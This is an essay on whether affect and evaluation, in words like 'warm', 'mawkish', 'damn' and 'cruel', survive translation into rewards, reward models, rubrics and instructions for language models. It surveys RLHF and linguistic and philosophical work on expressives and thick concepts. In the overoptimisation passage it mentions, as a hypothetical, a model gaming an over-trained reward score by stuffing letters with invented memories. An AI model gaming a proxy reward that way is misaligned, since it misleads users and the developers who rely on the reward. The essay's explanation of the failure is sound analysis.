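# Conveying Feeling and Value to AI Systems: What Rewards, Reward Models and Instructions Can Carry

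## The question, and the routes from human speech to an AI system's objective

People who build or use AI systems have to tell them what counts as doing well. Engineers write numerical reward rules, paid raters pick the better of two answers, users praise and complain, and anybody can type an instruction. Researchers call the wider problem value alignment. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025) reviews 172 articles on it and defines it as an ongoing process between people and autonomous agents that aims to express abstract values and put them into practice in differing contexts. Much of what people want to express comes in words that carry feeling or judgement, such as "tactful", "cruel" or "damn". The narrower question here is whether that feeling or judgement reaches the system, and what is lost on the way.

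Somebody asks an AI system to write a "warm but not mawkish" condolence letter to a friend whose father has died. People have long let others find the words for them on such occasions. According to Everyday Sociology Blog's *When Is Emotion “Real”?* (2026), Americans buy billions of greeting cards, and sympathy cards make up a significant share of everyday use.

Suppose an engineer finds the request too vague and restates it as "friendly words, moderate sentiment". The letter "We were sorry to learn of your loss and send you our kind regards" complies, but most people would find it cold. Limiting the amount of sentiment doesn't reliably prevent mawkishness either. "I sat in the car and cried for an hour when your sister rang" has a great deal of sentiment but need not be mawkish from an old friend, whereas "Heaven has a new gardener" is mawkish in only five words. Mawkishness seems to depend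 more on whether the sentiment is false, sickly or on display. But "false" and "sickly" are judgements too, so an engineer who adopts them still hasn't found neutral terms. A more patient engineer might do better, since one failed restatement is very little evidence that no good one exists.

### What the request contains

Part of the request simply describes the text as a letter to a friend whose father has died. Descriptive content is what a person could accept or deny without approving or disapproving of anything. Evaluative content presents something as good or bad, and affective content conveys or calls up a feeling. The word "mawkish" seems to have all three kinds of content. It picks out a certain sort of sentimental writing, condemns it, and makes many readers wince slightly.

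A thick concept both describes and evaluates, and philosophers disagree about whether anyone can separate the two parts. An expressive such as "damn" shows a speaker's feeling without describing it. Expressives have a property called descriptive ineffability, which means that speakers are never fully satisfied with a neutral paraphrase.

The line between description and evaluation is hard to draw. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* gives "square", "gold" and "wombat" as descriptive terms and "good", "bad" and "ought" as evaluative ones, but concedes that a neutral account may not get much further than listing the words people would generally place on the "is" side of "is" and "ought" and counting everything else as evaluative. Such an account may leave it vague where "honest" belongs. The entry also says that "painful" is plausibly descriptive. Describing a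 feeling, as "She is grieving" does, is different from conveying one, as "Oh, the poor woman" does. The person who asked for a warm letter presumably wants it to convey some feeling.

### How a model comes to have an objective

The system that writes the letter is a language model: a large network of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that takes in a stretch of text and gives a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

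P(x₁, …, x_T) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})

The model writes by repeatedly choosing a token and adding it to the text. In pretraining, developers adjust its parameters over an enormous body of text so that it assigns higher probabilities to the tokens that actually came next. Nobody marks which condolence letters are good at this stage, but the text includes such letters and people's complaints about overly sentimental ones.

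A pretrained model mostly just continues text. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives an example in which the pretrained model Llama 3.1 405B received the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplied George W. Bush, then continued with the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the place of 2009 in the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a model that had been trained further, answered in two sentences and stopped.

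That further training is called fine-tuning, and it uses a smaller, more carefully chosen set of material. In its simplest form, developers give the model questions paired with good answers. Someone who can write a good condolence letter can teach the model this way without defining "warm". Teaching is harder for someone who cannot write the letter, or cannot write thousands of them, but would recognize a good one.

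For that case developers use reinforcement learning. An agent (here the language model) does something and receives a number, the reward, and a training procedure then changes the parameters so that behaviour with high rewards becomes more likely. The rule that gives the number is the reward function. In the standard set-up, as Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, present it, the worth of a whole course of action is the sum of the rewards along the way:

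U = R(s₁, a₁) + R(s₂, a₂) + … + R(s_T, a_T)

Here s_t is the situation at step t and a_t is what the agent does in it. A letter typically gets one reward, for the finished text.

An engineer can write R by hand when the goal is to keep a pole balanced upright, but nobody knows how to write it for a condolence letter. Lambert traces the rise of reinforcement learning from human feedback to such hard-to-specify problems, and refers to the "often inexpressible nature" of individual preferences. The usual remedy is a reward model, a trained network that predicts human judgements and supplies the reward during training. Developers first fine-tune a language model to follow requests. They then collect people's choices between pairs of its answers and train the reward model on those choices. Finally, they have the language model write many answers, score each with the reward model, and adjust the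 language model's parameters to make high-scoring kinds of answers more likely.

### The routes

A person's wish can reach the system in at least five ways, and the condolence request comes out differently in each.

- A programmed reward turns it into a calculation. The engineer might give a point for every word on a list of friendly words and take one off for every angel.
- Comparisons between outputs turn it into verdicts. Raters read two letters and pick one, over and over, and the reward model converts the pattern of their picks into a score.
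- Emotional feedback turns it into a reaction to one particular draft: "this is lovely, thank you", or "God, no". Lambert counts an angry message among the signals that developers could use to tune a model. They would still have to convert it into something a training procedure can use.
- Written criteria turn it into a marking scheme. A rubric lists what a good answer does, usually with weights, and a second language model acts as judge. In the formula that *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives, the reward for answer y to request x is r(x, y) = Σₖ wₖ · s(cₖ, x, y), where s is the score on criterion cₖ and wₖ its weight. "Mentions something the father did" might carry a weight of 3 and "avoids stock phrases about heaven" a weight of 2.
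- Instructions leave the words as they are. The user types them, or a developer puts similar words into a constitution, a written account of how the model should behave and why. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, call this approach values-as-text: it records values as plain text, with no commitment about what values are or how they hang together, and relies on the language model to interpret it.

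In practice, the routes mix. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, has had a language model choose between two answers using a written principle, then used the choices as comparisons. Rubrics can also include subjective criteria. Lambert reproduces one for a request about museum exhibits in which including "exactly five distinct artifacts" and conveying "a sense of intrigue and mystery" are both hard rules. A judge model can check the first by counting, but to check the second it needs some grasp of what intrigue is, just as it would need some grasp of warmth to apply a rubric for the letter that simply read "is warm".

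### Paraphrase, conveyance and action

If the model returns a mawkish letter, there are three separate questions to ask: whether a speaker can restate the content of the request in neutral words, whether a speaker can get it across by any means at all, and whether the trained system acts on it. Concluding from the letter that the feeling in the request was too elusive to get through would be too quick, because it treats these as one question.

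In *Metaphor and That Certain 'Je Ne Sais Quoi'*, the philosopher Elisabeth Camp (2006) sets a standard for adequate paraphrase. A paraphrase must state literally and explicitly how the world would have to be for the speaker's claim to be true, or for some other speech act to be satisfied, so that a competent speaker of the language can understand it from the words and their arrangement alone. It leaves out whatever the speaker merely hinted at. It also leaves out what Camp calls a perspective, an overall way of organising one's thoughts about a subject, because a perspective sets no conditions that the world could meet or fail to meet. In the case of the letter, a neutral description would meet this standard if it fit all and only the letters the writer would accept as warm and not mawkish, even if it lost the wince. Someone who thinks the wince is part of the meaning will want a stricter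 test, and much of the dispute over paraphrase is about which test is right.

Camp argues that speakers can sometimes convey what they cannot state literally and explicitly. In one example, a person says that when their partner walked out, they were left standing on an icy mountain crag with nothing around them but thin cold air. The language has no word for that exact feeling, and the hearer may never have had it, but the hearer can still work it out by analogy, from a sense of what standing on the crag would be like. Speakers can also point, when there is something to point at. For example, they can mimic a drunk's braying voice and say "like that". Raters who choose between two letters are doing something close to pointing.

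Camp is writing about human hearers, however, and holds that solving such analogies takes imaginative skills, some of them empathetic. The philosophy of metaphor cannot settle whether a language model has these skills or reaches the same answer another way. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest imitation of human text as one other way, since language models appear to learn from it the roles that particular words play in our thinking, and so might approximate the meaning of many evaluative concepts.

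Then there is action. A model might sort mawkish letters from warm ones with great accuracy and go on writing mawkish ones, because its training rewarded them. It might also write letters that everyone finds warm although the word "warm" did no work, simply because letters of that sort had won the raters' comparisons. In neither case does the finished letter answer the question about conveying. (Whether the system feels anything as it writes is a further matter again, and a model could do well or badly on all three counts without our knowing.)

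The research literature often does not separate these questions. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on value alignment and found that 79% neither defined nor described what they meant by values, while 82% used preferences to stand in for them. The second figure may partly reflect the sample, which they gathered by following citations of four well-known works, most of them on training with human feedback, where one would expect preferences to dominate. Even so, equating a value with a preference assumes that a record of choices can carry what people care about, which is one of the things in doubt.

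### Where loss can occur

Some of the wish may be lost before any machine is involved. The person asking for the letter has a sense of the friend, the father and the friendship, but the request is only four words long. Camp cites an estimate that speech is about four times slower than the mental processes around it, so speakers say little and rely on hearers to infer the rest. Camp also points out that much ordinary talk is loose, and that restating it explicitly tends to leave something out while committing the speaker to more than they had in mind. The person asking may not have decided whether the letter could include a joke about the father's driving, and a list of criteria would force them to decide. Comparisons avoid some of these problems because a rater only has to choose, and Lambert notes that people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to produce a good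 one.

Information can also be lost in the format of the objective. A comparison records which letter a rater chose but not why. If one rater picks a letter because it is warmer and another picks the same letter because it is shorter, their entries in the data are identical. Edelman and colleagues give the example of someone who ranks career above relationships, where the ranking looks the same whether the reason is ambition or social pressure. The strength of a preference can be lost too. Lambert reports that in some early work, raters marked how strongly they preferred an answer on an eight-point scale, and the developers then reduced each mark to a simple choice to train the reward model.

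Training can lose information that the format preserved. The reward model's score is a proxy for what people want, and reinforcement learning is very good at finding whatever raises that score. Lambert writes that when a run goes on too long, the score typically keeps climbing while the real quality of the answers rises, peaks and then falls. If raters had mildly favoured letters that mention a memory of the dead man, a model trained too long on that score might put six invented memories into every letter.

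Wherever the objective still contains words, someone or something has to interpret them, for example by deciding what "mawkish" covers in a letter to this friend. Sometimes a developer does this. McKinlay and colleagues observe that guidelines for AI too often describe values in non-specific language, which leaves developers to interpret them for the case at hand, and to do so inconsistently. With a constitution or a typed request, the language model does the interpreting. Edelman and colleagues list, among the bad outcomes of values-as-text, AI moderators that ban members of minorities for reclaiming slurs. These moderators have a plainly worded rule and the slur itself in the text, but still misinterpret how the speaker is using it.

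Any of these failures can produce the same mawkish letter. To find the cause, an experimenter has to vary one thing and keep the rest constant. For example, they could ask the model to pick the mawkish letter out of a pair before asking it to write one, or test the same model once with the bare request and once with a rubric.

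## Emotive words and the limits of paraphrase

Linguists who ask whether speakers can put feeling into neutral words have mostly studied swear words and exclamations, because these have little other meaning. The handbook chapter *Expressive meaning* takes a pair of examples from D. Alan Cruse (1986). Someone in pain can say "I just felt a sudden sharp pain" or "Ouch!" Both convey much the same thing, but a listener can dispute only the first. Replying "No, you didn't" to "Ouch!" is odd, since the speaker hasn't claimed anything. Cruse found a weaker contrast in pairs such as "daddy" and "father" or "mug" and "face", which refer to the same things but differ in attitude.

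In *The expressive dimension* (2007), the linguist Christopher Potts argues that words like "damn" and "bastard" have an immediate effect on a conversation, although speakers are "invariably hard-pressed to articulate" what the words mean. Most later writers start from his theory.

### What sets expressives apart

Potts gives expressives six properties, and "That bastard Kresge is famous" illustrates several of them, including independence. A listener who answers "No, that's not true" denies that Kresge is famous, and can't sensibly continue with "He is a wonderful person". Potts's later lecture slides, *Expressives and the limits of compositionality* (2013), add evidence from short answers. If A says "I saw your fucking dog in the park", B can reply "No, you didn't", because the poor thing died last week. B's answer carries over the part about seeing the dog but not the swearing. Ordinary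 adjectives do carry over. If A says "I saw a shaggy dog" and B replies "I did too", B's dog can't have been hairless.

Another property is nondisplaceability, which means that the feeling belongs to the situation in which the word is spoken. "Maybe that bastard Kresge will be late again" leaves open whether Kresge will be late, but not whether the speaker dislikes him. Expressives also depend on a perspective, usually the speaker's. The linguist Angelika Kratzer found an exception in "My father screamed that he would never allow me to marry that bastard Webster", where the contempt is presumably the father's.

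Potts calls another property of expressives immediacy. Saying the word is enough to convey the feeling, much as saying "I promise" is enough to make a promise, and it is just as hard to take back. Expressives are also repeatable. "Damn, I left my damn keys in the damn car" sounds angrier with each "damn", whereas repeating "I'm angry!" between sentences just sounds repetitive.

The remaining property is descriptive ineffability. Native speakers asked what an expressive means tend to describe occasions for using it. Potts's slides include some attempted definitions from Urban Dictionary, a website where anyone can post one. One contributor defines "abso-fucking-lutely" as "Meaning absolutely, but with meaning." Contributors disagree about whether something "fan-fucking-tastic" is good. These attempts suggest that using a word fluently doesn't help much in defining it, though the contributors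 were partly joking and a careful lexicographer might do better.

### How "that damn dog" changes the context

In Potts's theory, a conversation has a context that includes the speaker, the time and a set of expressive indices. Each index is a triple:

⟨a, I, b⟩

Here a is whoever has the feeling, b is its target, and I is an interval between −1 and 1. The position of the interval shows whether the feeling is negative or positive, and its width shows how vague the feeling is. In an example from *Expressives, Majoratives, and Ineffability* (Mildenberger 2017), [−1, −0.2] is a vaguer dislike than [−1, −0.8]. *I like that damn paper* (Zimmermann 2007) explains that an expressive either adds a new index or replaces an old one, and that a replacement interval I′ must lie inside the old interval (I′ ⊆ I). A context can have only one index for each pair of a and b.

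Suppose that Ana starts talking about a neighbour's dog, and her listener has no idea how she feels about it. The interval covers the whole scale:

⟨Ana, [−1, 1], the dog⟩

Then she says, "That damn dog barked all night." The descriptive content is that the dog barked all night, which is true or false whatever she feels. Separately, "damn" narrows the interval. Sauerland (2007), in *Beyond Unpluggability*, referring to Potts's own entry for the word, represents strong dislike as a value between −1 and −0.5, which gives:

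⟨Ana, [−1, −0.5], the dog⟩

If Ana adds, "And now the damn thing is asleep," the interval might shrink again, say to [−1, −0.8], which would explain why repeating an expressive strengthens it. If she then calls the dog "sweetheart", she needs an interval around [0.5, 0.9], which isn't inside the current one. The remark therefore clashes under the theory, and a listener would probably take it as sarcasm. A sincere change of heart is harder to accommodate. Since intervals can only shrink, Ana seems to need a new context before she can express sincere affection for the dog.

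The mechanism is also supposed to explain why paraphrase fails. "Damn" stands for a change from one context to another, and a change of context isn't a proposition that another sentence could state. The linguist Bart Geurts asked why a speaker couldn't add the missing part, for example "and I now feel negatively towards the dog to the degree [−1, −0.6]". Potts replied that asking for a paraphrase of an index is like asking for a paraphrase of Chris Potts, because an index has propositional implications but is not itself a proposition.

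Mildenberger finds this reply strained, and it does concede a good deal. A listener usually wants to know the implications of an index, and "Ana can't stand that dog" reports them well enough, though it doesn't curse the dog. "She promised to come" likewise reports a promise without making one, but nobody concludes from this that promises can't be described.

Mildenberger thinks a paraphrase loses the force, or "punch", with which a speaker reaches the new interval. One piece of evidence is an argument from the philosopher Christopher Hom: "John got promoted. I dislike John. Therefore, that damn John got promoted." The premises seem to cover everything in the conclusion, yet the conclusion doesn't seem to follow. Adding detail to the premises doesn't help. Mildenberger tries replacing a slur for Germans with a long statement of the prejudices behind it, and finds the longer version tedious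 to say and impossible to spit out.

The intervals have problems of their own. In "Peter is a damn Republican, but I still like him as a person", Zimmermann points out, the speaker's dislike is for being a Republican and not for Peter, so b can't always be an individual. Zimmermann also notes that the rule would allow a word with the interval [−0.1, 0.1], for someone who definitely doesn't care, and doubts that any language has one. ("Meh" looks like a candidate.)

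Potts's 2013 slides raise a bigger difficulty by giving three ways to understand "Sam bought that damn bike". The speaker may be frustrated because they tried to stop Sam wasting $6,000, delighted because they hoped to borrow the bike, or commiserating with a friend who also keeps losing races to Sam. An interval of [−1, −0.5] is wrong for the delighted speaker. Potts's later position is "minimal semantics, radical pragmatics", which means that the word itself contributes very little and hearers work out the rest from the circumstances. If so, "damn" is hard to define partly because it has little meaning of its own. Potts still describes what each speaker is feeling in one plain sentence.

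Other linguists doubt that expressives need a separate dimension of meaning. Sauerland sketches an account in which "damn" is much like any other adjective, except that the dislike is always the speaker's own at the moment of speaking. He ends up dissatisfied with both this account and Potts's. Schlenker (2007), in *Expressive presuppositions*, treats the attitude as a presupposition, something the speaker takes for granted, just as someone who says "my sister's car" takes for granted that the sister has a car. Presuppositions about the speaker's own attitude are unusual in being self-fulfilling, because listeners assume that people know whom they dislike and so accept the attitude without discussion. On either account, the failure of paraphrase would need a different explanation from Potts's.

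### Words as instructions

Blakemore (2011), in *On the descriptive ineffability of expressive meaning*, distinguishes words that encode concepts from words that encode procedures, which are instructions for interpreting what the speaker says. "Dog" encodes a concept, while "but" is a standard example of a word that encodes a procedure. Potts (2006), in *Into the conventional-implicature dimension*, compares "Thora is a baby, but she is quiet" with the same sentence using "and". Both sentences describe Thora identically, though "but" also leads the hearer to look for a contrast, in this case that babies are not usually quiet.

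Blakemore applies the same idea to "damn". Someone who hears "that damn dog" would use tone of voice and other cues to look for a feeling that the speaker might have about the dog. Speakers can't paraphrase the word because it doesn't express a concept they could put in other words. Blakemore compares such words to gestures and tone of voice, which also guide a listener without naming anything. This account seems to handle Sam's bike better than the intervals do, since the same instruction can lead to frustration in one setting and delight in another.

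Potts explains repetition and ineffability with the same mechanism, but Blakemore argues that certain kinds of repetition need a different explanation. "It rained and rained and rained" contains no swear word but still conveys more than "It rained for a long time". On Blakemore's view, the hearer assumes that the repetition is worth the extra effort of processing it, and so looks for further effects, such as the thought of long afternoons stuck indoors. These effects are only weakly communicated, because the speaker trusts the hearer to supply them from memory and imagination and probably has no definite list in mind. A paraphrase would commit the speaker to too much, as it would with the loose talk that Camp describes.

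### Whether only feeling resists paraphrase

If "damn" and "but" both encode instructions, "but" should also be hard to paraphrase, and it is. Geurts (2007), in *Really fucking brilliant*, objects to Potts that "the", "because", "green" and "languid" are hard to explain too, and nobody calls them expressives. Blakemore's procedures might account for "the" and "because", but they are less help with "green", which presumably encodes a concept. Potts had already granted part of the point in 2006, writing that an accurate paraphrase of "but" might be impossible and that one of "even" was certainly very hard to find. Potts thought this might support a separate dimension of meaning for all such words, but even then the difficulty wouldn't be limited to words that express feeling.

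Drożdżowicz (2016), in *Descriptive ineffability reconsidered*, goes further and argues that ineffability is a poor test for any type of meaning, because the words that people struggle to paraphrase don't match the types of meaning that linguists distinguish. The paper attributes several of the patterns more to speakers' lifetime experience, and some words are, on this view, hard to paraphrase only because speakers have had little practice explaining them. Most adults have had to tell a child what a chair is, for instance, but few have had to explain "however". A language teacher would probably explain "however" better than a native speaker who has never taught.

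Berškytė (2022), in *The Ineffable Case of Expressives*, argues that descriptive ineffability is unique to expressives. An expressive is ineffable if no suitable descriptive paraphrase captures its full meaning. Mildenberger agrees with Berškytė that "the" is not ineffable, arguing that it has no force for a paraphrase to lose.

People do seem to be dissatisfied with different things when they try to explain "the" and "damn". Someone who can't explain "the" might read an account in a good grammar book and accept it as what they had been trying to say. Someone who reads that "damn" shows strong irritation with the dog may agree with every word and still feel that saying so is a poor substitute for swearing. This supports a narrower version of Berškytė's claim, that expressives are peculiar because even a correct description doesn't replace them. It doesn't follow that the description leaves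 out any information about the speaker.

Berškytė also answers critics who say that some expressives have adequate paraphrases. One of them, Mildenberger, thinks that positive expressives do. "Thank you, sweetheart" becomes "Thank you. You're a loveable person and I have feelings of affection for you." "Tom passed away last night" becomes "Tom died in a peaceful and dignified way last night." Mildenberger finds these paraphrases more cumbersome but just as affectionate or polite, and suggests that positive expressives lose nothing in paraphrase because they had little punch to begin with, unlike insults, which people spit out.

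The examples are not very convincing. A husband who told his wife that he had feelings of affection for her, instead of calling her sweetheart, would sound impersonal. Mildenberger accepts that a considerate person may say "passed away" even when the death was long and painful. Using the paraphrase "in a peaceful and dignified way" for such a death would be a lie, so the two can't mean the same. "Loveable" and "dignified" are also evaluative words, so even a successful paraphrase of this sort wouldn't be neutral. Mildenberger admits to having few cases and no general theory of positive expressives. But the more modest claim that force matters less for endearments than for insults probably still holds.

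None of this shows that words for thick concepts, such as "cruel", behave like "damn".

### Showing a quality instead of describing it

The idea that feelings can't be put into words has an older, more ambitious version, which the philosopher Silvia Jonas traces to Kant. Kant held that aesthetic ideas provoke "more thought than admits of expression in a concept". Schopenhauer, Heidegger and Adorno, among others, later argued that art communicates something that language cannot.

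A more moderate view in aesthetics accepts only part of this. The melancholy of a particular melody may be so fine-grained that no description would distinguish it from the melancholy of a hundred other melodies. But two people who have just heard the melody can refer to exactly what they heard by saying "that melancholy quality". The word "melancholy" directs their attention, and the melody provides the detail. On this view the quality is ineffable only in the sense that no description can capture it. People can still use language to pick it out, because words like "that" are as much a part of language as adjectives are.

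Pointing works the same way for a shade of paint, so feeling may not be special here. The philosopher Ronald de Sousa attributes ineffability to translating experience, which isn't made of concepts, into language, which is. Silva, in *The Ineffable as Radical*, follows de Sousa in noting that this would make every perception ineffable, including colour, and proposes that emotion differs because its content is evaluative. Grief presents a death as a loss, whereas a paint sample only presents a colour. If Silva is right, someone who plays a friend a mournful passage and says "like that" wants the friend to notice more than the sound.

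Expressing a feeling may resemble pointing. Tumulty, in *Modeling Expressing on Demonstrating*, compares the link between a state and the behaviour that expresses it to the link between a phrase like "that dog" and the dog. A groan or a "damn" would then present a feeling to the listener without describing it. Kuzeev (2022), in *Ineffability as a Linguistic Problem*, finds that everyday speakers and literary writers use several methods to convey what they can't describe, including pointing and leaving words out, and considers figurative language the most important.

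So a failed paraphrase does not imply failed communication. People learn to use and understand "damn" without anyone defining it for them, mostly from hearing others swear. In an experiment by Jesse Harris and Potts, reported in the 2013 slides, participants read, for example, that the speaker's classmate Heidi said a judge had awarded her a lousy prize at the science fair, and then: "The cretin was probably taking bribes." They had to decide whether the low opinion of the judge belonged to the speaker, Heidi or both. Most answers attributed it to the speaker, but context made a difference. In the fitted model, the chance of attributing the view to Heidi alone was 17% when the prize was "lousy" and 7% when it was "great". Hearers evidently combined the insult with what they knew of the people involved. Participants judged only whose opinion it was, so the experiment doesn't show whether they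 understood exactly what the speaker felt.

Examples can convey what definitions cannot, but they have limits too. "That melancholy quality" means nothing to someone who can't hear or remember the melody. A person who wants a warm condolence letter could hand over one they admire and say "like this", and the writer might copy its length or its references to God. Adding a second letter that is just as long and religious, but mawkish, as an example of what they don't want would rule out both mistakes. If neither letter contains a joke, though, the pair wouldn't settle whether the writer may joke about the dead father's driving. A good definition of warmth, if one existed, might settle that.

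## Whether words like "cruel" and "tactful" can be replaced by neutral descriptions

Many words, such as "warm" and "mawkish", both describe and evaluate. In 2008, reviewers called the film *Brideshead Revisited* dull, perfunctory and empty. Calling it bad would have been no less critical but would have told readers much less about the film. Roberts (2011), in *Shapelessness and the Thick*, uses these reviews to contrast thin concepts, such as bad, with thick ones, such as dull.

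The philosopher Bernard Williams coined the term "thick concept" in 1985, and the usual examples are cruel, tactful, selfish and courageous. These words have far more descriptive content than "damn". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a bad act is selfish only if it also gives the agent some priority over other people. Because of this content, it may seem that such a word could be split into a neutral description and a verdict, and the description given to somebody who had never heard the word. (Edelman and colleagues' "thick models of value" are a proposal about how AI systems should represent what people care about.)

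### Splitting "tactful" in two

Let T be some neutral description. Saying that an act is tactful when it is T and also good won't do, because the act might be good for some other reason. Suppose T were "avoids mentioning a painful subject". A surgeon who removes a patient's appendix without mentioning the patient's divorce does something that is T and good, but nobody would call the operation tactful. In the simplest analysis that Roberts considers, the goodness therefore has to come from T:

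x is tactful if and only if x is T and x is good in virtue of being T

For "cruel", the verdict would be "bad".

Finding a suitable T is harder. Philippa Foot suggested in 1958 that an act is rude if it causes offence by indicating a lack of respect. She argued that nobody could consistently accept this description of an act and deny that it was rude. If she is right, a plain description can commit a speaker to a verdict. Critics reply with words whose verdicts they reject, such as "lewd". By Foot's reasoning, "this is an overt sexual display" would lead to "this is lewd", and then to "this is bad in a certain way", yet plenty of people would accept the first statement and reject the last. This doesn't quite refute Foot, since a word can apply to something even if a speaker refuses to use it. A simpler objection is that Foot's description may not be neutral. Deciding whether a guest who arrives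 forty minutes late has shown a lack of respect is very close to deciding whether the guest has been rude.

### Whether the verdict is part of the meaning

Philosophers also disagree about how words like "cruel" convey a verdict. The verdict might be part of what "cruel" means, as being unmarried is part of what "bachelor" means. Or listeners might merely infer it, as a guest might infer from "There is the door" that the host would like them to leave. The host could add "but I'm not saying you should go" without contradiction, whereas it would be a contradiction to call a man a bachelor and then say he is married.

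Willemsen and Reuter (2021), in *Separating the evaluative from the descriptive*, used this difference as a test. They recruited 868 English speakers online, taught them what "contradict" means, and analysed the answers of the 779 who passed a short check. Each participant read sentences of a single type, in which a speaker said something and then took part of it back with the words "but by that I am not saying". Participants rated whether the speaker had contradicted herself, from 1 (definitely not) to 9 (definitely yes).

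| The speaker says | The speaker takes back | Mean rating for this type of sentence |
|---|---|---|
| "This chocolate is good value-for-money" | that they should buy it | 2.70 |
| "Zoe ate some of the cookies" | that Zoe left any | 3.04 |
| "Amy is friendly" | anything positive about Amy | 6.22 |
| "Amy is rude" | anything negative about Amy | 7.21 |
| "This is a couch" | that it is furniture | 7.33 |

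Sentences about Amy's behaviour gave similar results to those about her character, with means of 5.98 for positive words and 7.29 for negative ones. Taking back the verdict therefore seems much more like denying that a couch is furniture than like taking back a hint. "Cruel" had the highest rating of the twelve evaluative words, at 8.05 for behaviour, and "honest" had the lowest, at 5.12. The experiment didn't include "tactful".

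No theory of thick concepts had predicted the gap between positive and negative words. Willemsen and Reuter suggest that people can easily imagine someone being too honest, but struggle to imagine someone being cruel for the right reasons. Participants took slightly longer over positive words (7.49 seconds against 6.60, for behaviour), which fits this explanation. But the gap also appeared for character, where the explanation is weaker because it is harder to find fault with honesty as a lasting trait. Willemsen and Reuter also suggest that calling people cruel damages their reputation, so participants may have been unwilling to let the speaker take it back, in which case the ratings for negative words partly measure disapproval.

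Even if we accept the results, they don't show whether the description in "cruel" can be separated from the verdict. Participants would presumably give high ratings either way. The results do make it unlikely that a neutral phrase could mean the same as "cruel", but a phrase with a different meaning could still be useful if it applied to exactly the same acts.

### McDowell's outsider

In a 1981 paper, "Non-cognitivism and Rule-Following", John McDowell argued against assuming that such a phrase must exist. Philosophers call this the disentangling argument. Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* uses the example of "chaste", for which the argument runs roughly as follows:

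1. Suppose that "chaste" combines approval with a neutral description, D, and that D fits exactly the things that are chaste.
2. An outsider with no feeling for the sexual morality behind the word could then work out D by watching what people call chaste.
3. Using D, the outsider could apply "chaste" correctly to new cases without ever seeing the point of it.
4. But no outsider could do that.
5. So D does not exist.

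Williams thought that even an anthropologist has to "grasp imaginatively" the point of a word like "cruel" to predict how people will use it. The argument depends mostly on step 4, and the main support for that step is that many philosophers find the alternative implausible. An observer with ten thousand examples might predict the word's use better than these philosophers expect.

Roberts thinks that later writers have expected too much from the argument. It works against the simplest analysis if T alone is supposed to pick out the tactful acts, but it doesn't rule out other two-part analyses. Simon Blackburn, for example, imagines people who say "fat" with a sneer but might exempt the singer Pavarotti because they admire him for other reasons. Everyone they sneer at is fat, so the word has a neutral part, but an outsider who knew only this would wrongly expect them to sneer at Pavarotti.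 This analysis escapes McDowell's argument only if nobody can list all such exceptions, because a longer description that included them could serve as D.

D might also exist without being part of the word's meaning. People used "water" competently long before anyone discovered that water is H₂O. Similarly, "tactful" might mean only "good because of certain features to do with concern for other people's feelings", without specifying which ones. Whether the argument defeats this analysis depends on how strictly one reads step 4. If an outsider would only be very unlikely to find D, D may well exist, and Roberts counts the analysis as safe. If an outsider could not find D even in principle, the argument threatens any view on which D exists, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out.

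### Whether cruel acts have anything neutral in common

McDowell also suggested why the outsider would fail. Cruel acts may have nothing in common that we can describe in neutral terms. This is the thesis of shapelessness, where the "shape" of a concept is whatever the things it applies to have in common. Margaret Little's examples of cruelty include kicking a dog, teasing somebody who is easily hurt and forgetting to ask a person to a party, whereas a spinal tap is painful but not cruel. (Forgetting seems more thoughtless than cruel, but leaving someone out on purpose would make the same point.) In Simon Kirchin's example, refusing to share chocolate with a small child can be cruel, or kind if the aim is to protect her teeth. If somebody has just hurt her feelings, it might be kinder to share it after all.

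Tact varies in the same way. Roberts observes that it can be tactful to slip out of a conversation unnoticed, or to stay and draw attention to oneself. Interrupting is often impolite, but it may be tactful if it stops the other person from blundering. A rough description such as "has something to do with other people's feelings" might fit most tactful acts, but it also fits many tactless ones.

If tact is shapeless, a new neutral word for it wouldn't help, because tactful acts would have no neutral feature in common for the word to name. Animals vary enormously in their physical make-up, but unlike tactful acts, they do share a neutral feature, which is that they are animals.

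Roberts argues that anyone who thinks thick concepts can't be split has to accept both shapelessness and a form of particularism, the view that there are no true and useful general principles about what makes an act tactful. But shapelessness isn't enough to show that a concept can't be split. Someone could still separate "good" from the rest of the concept by saying that tactful acts are good because of features that have nothing neutral in common. To rule this out, a defender of unsplittable concepts has to add that calling an act tactful is already an evaluation, and not a way of calling it good. Roberts admits there is no conclusive argument for or against shapelessness.

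Väyrynen's *Shapelessness in Context* points out that the thesis could mean only that the meaning of "cruel" doesn't include a neutral description of cruel acts. The consequences philosophers usually draw from it require a stronger claim, that cruel acts share no neutral similarity at all, even one that people could discover only by investigation, as they discovered that water is H₂O.

Väyrynen also doubts that the examples show anything special about evaluation. It seems impossible to say what all painful things have in common without relying on an understanding of "painful", which isn't an evaluative word. Philosophers have struggled to define even "horse" and "red". The failure to define "cruel" might therefore be an ordinary failure of definition, much as Geurts argued that "green" is as hard to explain as "damn". "Cruel" would still be hard to define, but children learn "horse" and "red"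 from examples, and they may learn "cruel" the same way if it is hard to define for the same reasons.

### The argument from learning

Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000), in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, begin with how moral judgements change when new information changes the description of an act. People might think somebody was wrong to break a promise, change their minds on learning that this saved a life, then return to their first judgement on learning that it also led to many more deaths.

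*Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (Tsu, 2012) sets out the argument from learning. People learn a word from a limited number of cases, yet they can apply it to new ones. Jackson, Pettit and Smith think the best explanation is that people have learned to recognize something that all the cases have in common. It might be enormously complex, and it might consist of alternatives. Wittgenstein held that games share no single feature and are connected only by overlapping resemblances. But if every game has at least one of several features, games have that in common.

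Tsu has several objections. If the common feature is simple enough to learn, it is puzzling that nobody has stated it, and if it is too complex to state, somebody needs to explain how people learn it. The psychologist Eleanor Rosch found that people identify robins as birds faster than they identify penguins as birds, which suggests that they compare cases with typical examples rather than look for a feature that all birds share. People also make assumptions that they are ready to give up. If they are told that Tweety is a bird, they assume that it can fly until they hear that it is a penguin.

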